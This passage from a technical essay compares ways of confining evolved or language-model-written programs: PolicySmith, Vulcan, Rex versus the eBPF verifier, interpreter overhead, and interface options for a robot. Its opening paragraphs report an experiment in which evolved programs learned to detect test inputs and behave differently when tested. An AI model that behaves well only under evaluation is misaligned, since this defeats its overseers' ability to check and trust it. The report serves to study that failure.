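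Tests can also select for programs that behave differently when they are not being tested. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. The system tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop copying themselves during the test, so they passed and then copied quickly in the main population.

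Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the main population. Some tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and removing programs that began copying too fast. The robot's heat total is similar, because the firmware applies it whenever the program runs, not only during tests.

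## What confinement costs the search

Coarser motor timing would make the example robot steer clumsily, and most of the other limits in the design cost the search something too. They can do so in four ways:

1. The instruction set cannot express some useful behaviors. The range that it can express is its *expressiveness*.
2. The validator rejects some safe programs.
3. Programs run more slowly, so the search tests fewer of them or each one gets less done.
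4. People have to design the interface between the evolved program and everything else.

### Measuring the costs

A builder can test an instruction set's expressiveness by writing a good controller by hand and trying to translate it into those instructions. For example, a robot that covers a floor in parallel lanes has to turn left at one wall and right at the next, so it must remember which way it last turned. The robot's original instruction set could not express this because it had no memory. Adding `LOAD` and `STORE`, which use 16 bytes of memory, made it possible.

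Evolution may still fail to find such a program, so the builder also needs to run the search several times with and without the new instructions, as Bryson and Ofria did in Avida, and compare the results.

The validator's rejection rate overstates how many safe programs the search loses, because many rejected programs are unsafe. The builder needs a slower but exact check, such as the solver in K2, to tell which rejected programs were safe. Suppose a sound validator rejects 200 of 1,000 candidates and the exact check finds that 150 of those were unsafe. The search has lost 50 of 850 safe programs, or about 6%. The example robot avoids this loss because its validator only has to check a genome's length.

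Slower execution is easy to time. Human work is harder to measure, but the hours spent on the interface and the number of revisions it needed give a rough idea.

### PolicySmith

*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, a system that evolves code under two levels of restriction. A language model writes the rules that computers use for routine decisions about storage and networks. The user supplies a template that lists the inputs and the constraints the code must follow. A checker returns error messages to the model, an evaluator scores the programs that pass, and the best ones become examples for the next round.

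One task was web caching. A cache keeps copies of data that people may request again, and it must remove something when it is full. The model wrote a function that gives each stored object a priority, and fixed code removed the object with the lowest priority. The function ran in a simulator with few restrictions, and 92% of candidates compiled at the first attempt.

The team ran eight searches, each on a different recording of real storage traffic. Each search used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, to produce 500 candidates in 20 rounds. Every search found a function that matched or beat all 14 existing policies on its own recording, and the model fees for all eight came to about $7.

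The other task was congestion control, which decides how much data a computer may send before the receiver acknowledges it. Part of the link stays idle if the limit is too low, and packets wait in a queue if it is too high. Linux runs this code in the kernel, where a mistake can crash the machine.

PolicySmith therefore put only the decision in an eBPF program. Each time the kernel had to update the limit, the program calculated a new one and wrote it to a shared table. The rest of the congestion-control code stayed fixed, and the eBPF verifier served as the checker.

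Of 100 candidates, 63 passed the verifier at first, another 19 passed after the model saw the error messages, and 18 did not pass. The most common errors were using floating-point arithmetic, which is not allowed in kernel programs, and failing to check for division by zero.

The gap between 92% and 63% doesn't measure how many safe programs the verifier rejected. The ban on floating-point arithmetic limits what programs can express, but a missing check for division by zero can be a real fault, and the two tasks differ in difficulty. The restrictions did add work, since the model had to write about 1.6 candidates for each one that passed at first, compared with 1.1 for caching. At less than a dollar for 500 caching candidates, the added cost is small, though it would probably be larger for random mutation, which doesn't use the rules or the error messages.

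The team then tested the accepted programs on an emulated 12-megabit-per-second link with a 20-millisecond delay. The programs used between 23% and 98% of the link's capacity, and the average wait in the queue ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds. A program that leaves three quarters of the link idle breaks none of the verifier's rules, so only the evaluator can eliminate it. The team didn't search for the best congestion controller, so the experiment doesn't show how well evolution can do under the verifier.

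### Vulcan

The same team's Vulcan system has a narrower interface. As Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *VULCAN*, explain, evolution usually writes a single *stateless* function, one that remembers nothing between calls. The function takes one of two forms:

- A VALUE function returns a number that fixed code uses directly, such as a processor speed or the amount of data to send.
- A RANK function scores one object at a time. Fixed code sorts the objects by score and acts on those at the top, for instance by removing them from a cache.

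Any number the function returns is a valid policy, though it may be a bad one. Fixed code manages the list of stored objects, so the language model can't corrupt the list or leave it out of date.

This guarantee covers the decision but not the code that makes it. The functions in the caching and memory experiments were ordinary C++, which can write to the wrong address or loop forever. Vulcan discards candidates that fail during evaluation, but by then they have already run. A builder who needs containment would still have to run the function in an interpreter or check it with a validator.

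To find out how many tasks fit the two forms, Dwivedula and colleagues surveyed all 660 papers from two leading systems conferences between 2021 and 2025. They used a language model to help identify 234 resource-management tasks. They could express 71 as VALUE tasks and 158 as RANK tasks, but could not express the other five in either form.

However, a task may fit a form that excludes its best solutions. One of the team's experiments concerned computers with both fast and slow memory, where software decides which blocks of data, called pages, to move to the fast part. A VALUE function could set a threshold, and fixed code would move every page with more accesses than that. But earlier research had argued that any single threshold would misclassify some pages, so the team used a RANK function instead. The resulting policies improved performance by 2.5% to 7.9% over the best existing ones.

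The caching results were more mixed. The team sorted 106 recordings into ten groups and ran a separate search for each. The evolved function beat all 13 existing policies in three groups, by 1.94%, 21.4% and 69%. It came second in four groups and third in the other three. The percentages show how much more the evolved function reduced cache misses than the best existing policy did, with both reductions measured against removing the oldest object. If the best existing policy reduced misses by 10%, a 69% improvement would mean a reduction of 16.9%.

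### Why a narrow interface can help

A narrow interface can help the search because fewer candidates fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Vulcan's searches did not have to evolve code for sorting a list, and GPT-4o mini was good enough to write the caching functions. Dwivedula and colleagues argue that language models cannot yet reliably write a whole caching or scheduling system, and cite research in which coding agents succeeded at most about half the time on large systems code.

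That argument gets weaker as models improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine also made large gains with a much broader interface, which let its agents rewrite their own tools and workflow.

A narrow interface rules out any behavior that depends on information the builder omitted. The memory system that Vulcan built on had counted accesses to each page over a single half-second window. The team extended this to 20 windows to give evolved functions ten seconds of history, which a stateless function could not have collected itself.

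The fixed code around the function also limits what evolution can find. In another caching experiment, the team replaced the scoring function with several functions that move objects between up to five queues. This allowed policies that a scoring function cannot express. It also ruled out slow policies, because every queue operation takes the same short time regardless of cache size.

In the queue experiment, the search found policies that beat all 17 existing ones in the two groups tested, by 1.0% and 3.2%. The scoring function had come third and second in those groups. The results are not directly comparable, because the queue experiment treated all objects as the same size, but they suggest that changing a narrow interface may help as much as widening it. People still had to come up with the queues, since Vulcan leaves the choice of inputs, the surrounding code and the evaluator to them.

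### The dispute over the eBPF verifier

The verifier also rejects safe eBPF programs that people write by hand. In *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 72 changes that developers had made to three popular eBPF projects after the verifier rejected their code, and the original programs were all safe.

In 27 cases, the developers broke a program into smaller ones to stay within the verifier's limits. In 22, they rewrote source code so that the compiler would produce bytecode the verifier would accept. BMC, which speeds up a widely used caching server, should have needed only two eBPF programs, but its developers had to split it into seven. The study shows that wrong rejections create extra work for developers, but it doesn't measure how often they happen, because the team looked only for changes related to verifier problems.

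Rex, the system that Jia and colleagues built, doesn't use the verifier. Programmers write in a safe subset of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. A small amount of fixed code handles what the compiler can't check, for example by stopping a program that runs too long. The Rex version of BMC has 326 lines, compared with 513 for the eBPF version. On eight processor cores, it handled 1.98 million requests per second, compared with 1.92 million for the eBPF version.

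The builder then has to trust the Rust compiler, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge is larger than the verifier. The builder also has to trust Rex's interface to the kernel, about 3,500 lines of Rust, of which 360 use the language's unsafe features. Rex is meant to catch programming mistakes rather than attacks. That may be enough for human programmers, but an evolutionary search could accidentally trigger bugs in the compiler, just as it could in the verifier.

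The kernel developers have responded mainly by improving the verifier. Alden (2025), in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions*, reports a talk by Alexei Starovoitov, a lead developer of eBPF, on why correctly written programs should not reach the verifier's limit of one million instructions. But Zingerman (2026), in slides from the developers' 2026 conference titled *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, explains that even modest loops can reach the limit when nested, because the verifier follows loops one pass at a time. Three nested loops of 100 passes each make a million passes. Programmers can avoid this with special loop functions, but have to rewrite ordinary loops to use them.

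Zingerman's solution is *scalar evolution*, which describes a variable with a formula instead of following it through every pass of a loop. If a counter starts at 0 and grows by 1, its value after $k$ passes is $k$. A loop that stops when the counter reaches 64 can use only the values 0 to 63, and the verifier can compute this range without simulating 64 passes.

In November 2026, developers were adding this method to the Linux kernel. One change lets the verifier recalculate a pointer after the program has checked the number used to compute it. With that change, the program in the earlier example of a 64-entry table could calculate the address first and test the packet byte afterwards.

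The two sides are also converging. Starovoitov is working on support for writing eBPF programs in Rust, but says in *Rust-BPF updates* (2026) that full support needs a more fundamental rewrite of the verifier. Aniket Gattani of Google admits in *Slaying the BPF Verifier* (2026) that the first version of Rex had "considerable architectural and performance trade-offs" because of its runtime protection. A new version moves those checks into the compiler. Either approach could help a search waste fewer candidates, but both add complicated code to the trusted base.

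Solleza and colleagues propose small special-purpose languages in which every valid program passes the verifier. The designers of such a language test each basic operation against the verifier in advance. If a longer program would fail, the compiler keeps only the basic operations in the kernel and moves the rest to an ordinary program outside it.

This suits evolutionary search well because one careful design can serve every candidate. But it restricts the language. One language that Solleza and colleagues consider has no loops or recursion, and another would need its pointer operations removed. Programs that pass may also be slow, since moving work out of the kernel takes time.

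### Slower execution

Safety checks during execution can take very little time. On a server, Jia and colleagues measured 42.6 nanoseconds for an empty Rex program and 42.1 for an empty eBPF program. Acquiring and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds in Rex and 130 in eBPF, partly because Rex records which locks to release if the program fails. But both systems run compiled machine code. An interpreter is slower because it needs many machine instructions for each bytecode instruction.

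The size of the slowdown depends on the chip and the interpreter, so the builder should write the same routine in bytecode and in machine code and time both on the robot. Suppose the example robot's chip runs at 16 million cycles per second, and an operation takes 60 cycles in the interpreter but 2 as machine code. Bytecode is then 30 times slower. A program that uses its full budget of 200 instructions takes 12,000 cycles, or 0.75 milliseconds. The interpreter runs once every 20 milliseconds, so the program uses less than 4% of the processor's time.

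It also doesn't slow the search, because each trial on the real floor lasts a minute anyway. In a simulator, it might. If a trial needs time $n$ to run the program as machine code and time $p$ for everything else, and bytecode is $s$ times slower, the whole search takes longer by a factor of

$$\frac{p + sn}{p + n}.$$

If simulating the robot's movement takes 4 milliseconds and running the program takes 0.2 milliseconds, the same 30-fold slowdown of the program lengthens each trial from 4.2 to 10 milliseconds, a factor of about 2.4. The laptop would run 360,000 trials an hour instead of 857,000.

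Heavy calculation is a bigger problem. Suppose the robot had a camera with 64 by 64 pixels, and a program needed ten instructions for each pixel. With a large enough instruction budget, the interpreter would take about 154 milliseconds per image, nearly eight times the 20 milliseconds available. Machine code would take about 5 milliseconds. The builder could add a host function that processes the image and returns, say, the position of the brightest spot. The program would then be fast enough, but the builder would have decided in advance that the brightest spot is what matters. Translating bytecode into machine code avoids that decision but adds the translator to the trusted base, and the errors in Wasmtime's compilers show the risk.

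### Three interfaces for the example robot

The builder of the example robot could choose a much narrower interface than bytecode. The firmware could divide the distance reading into eight ranges and set the forward speed itself, and the genome could be a table with one turn rate for each range, from -100 to 100. That gives $201^8$ possible genomes, or about $3 \times 10^{18}$, compared with $10^{308}$ for the bytecode. Changing any entry would change how the robot steers in one of the distance ranges, while in the short bytecode program 59 of the 64 instructions do nothing.

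A much broader interface would let a language model write the controller in safe Rust, and a compiler on the laptop would turn it into machine code for the robot. The chip's memory protection unit would limit which memory the program could write to, and a hardware timer would stop it if it ran too long.

If a handwritten bytecode program covers hardly more floor than the best evolved table, the table is better because it leaves much less to trust. The safety code stays in firmware under all three interfaces.

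| Interface | What it permits | What the builder must trust | What the search loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: a table of eight turn rates | Steering that depends on the current distance | The table lookup, the speed control and the safety code | Control of speed, and anything that needs memory, such as alternating left and right turns |
| Medium: 64 bytecode instructions with 16 bytes of memory | Loops, memory and separate requests for each wheel, through three host functions | The interpreter, the host functions and the safety code | Heavy calculation, such as processing camera images |
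| Broad: safe Rust compiled to machine code | Any calculation that fits the chip's memory and time limit, through the same three host functions | The Rust compiler, the host functions, the memory protection unit and its settings, the timer and the safety code | Most random mutations, because the results don't compile, and the time needed to compile each candidate |
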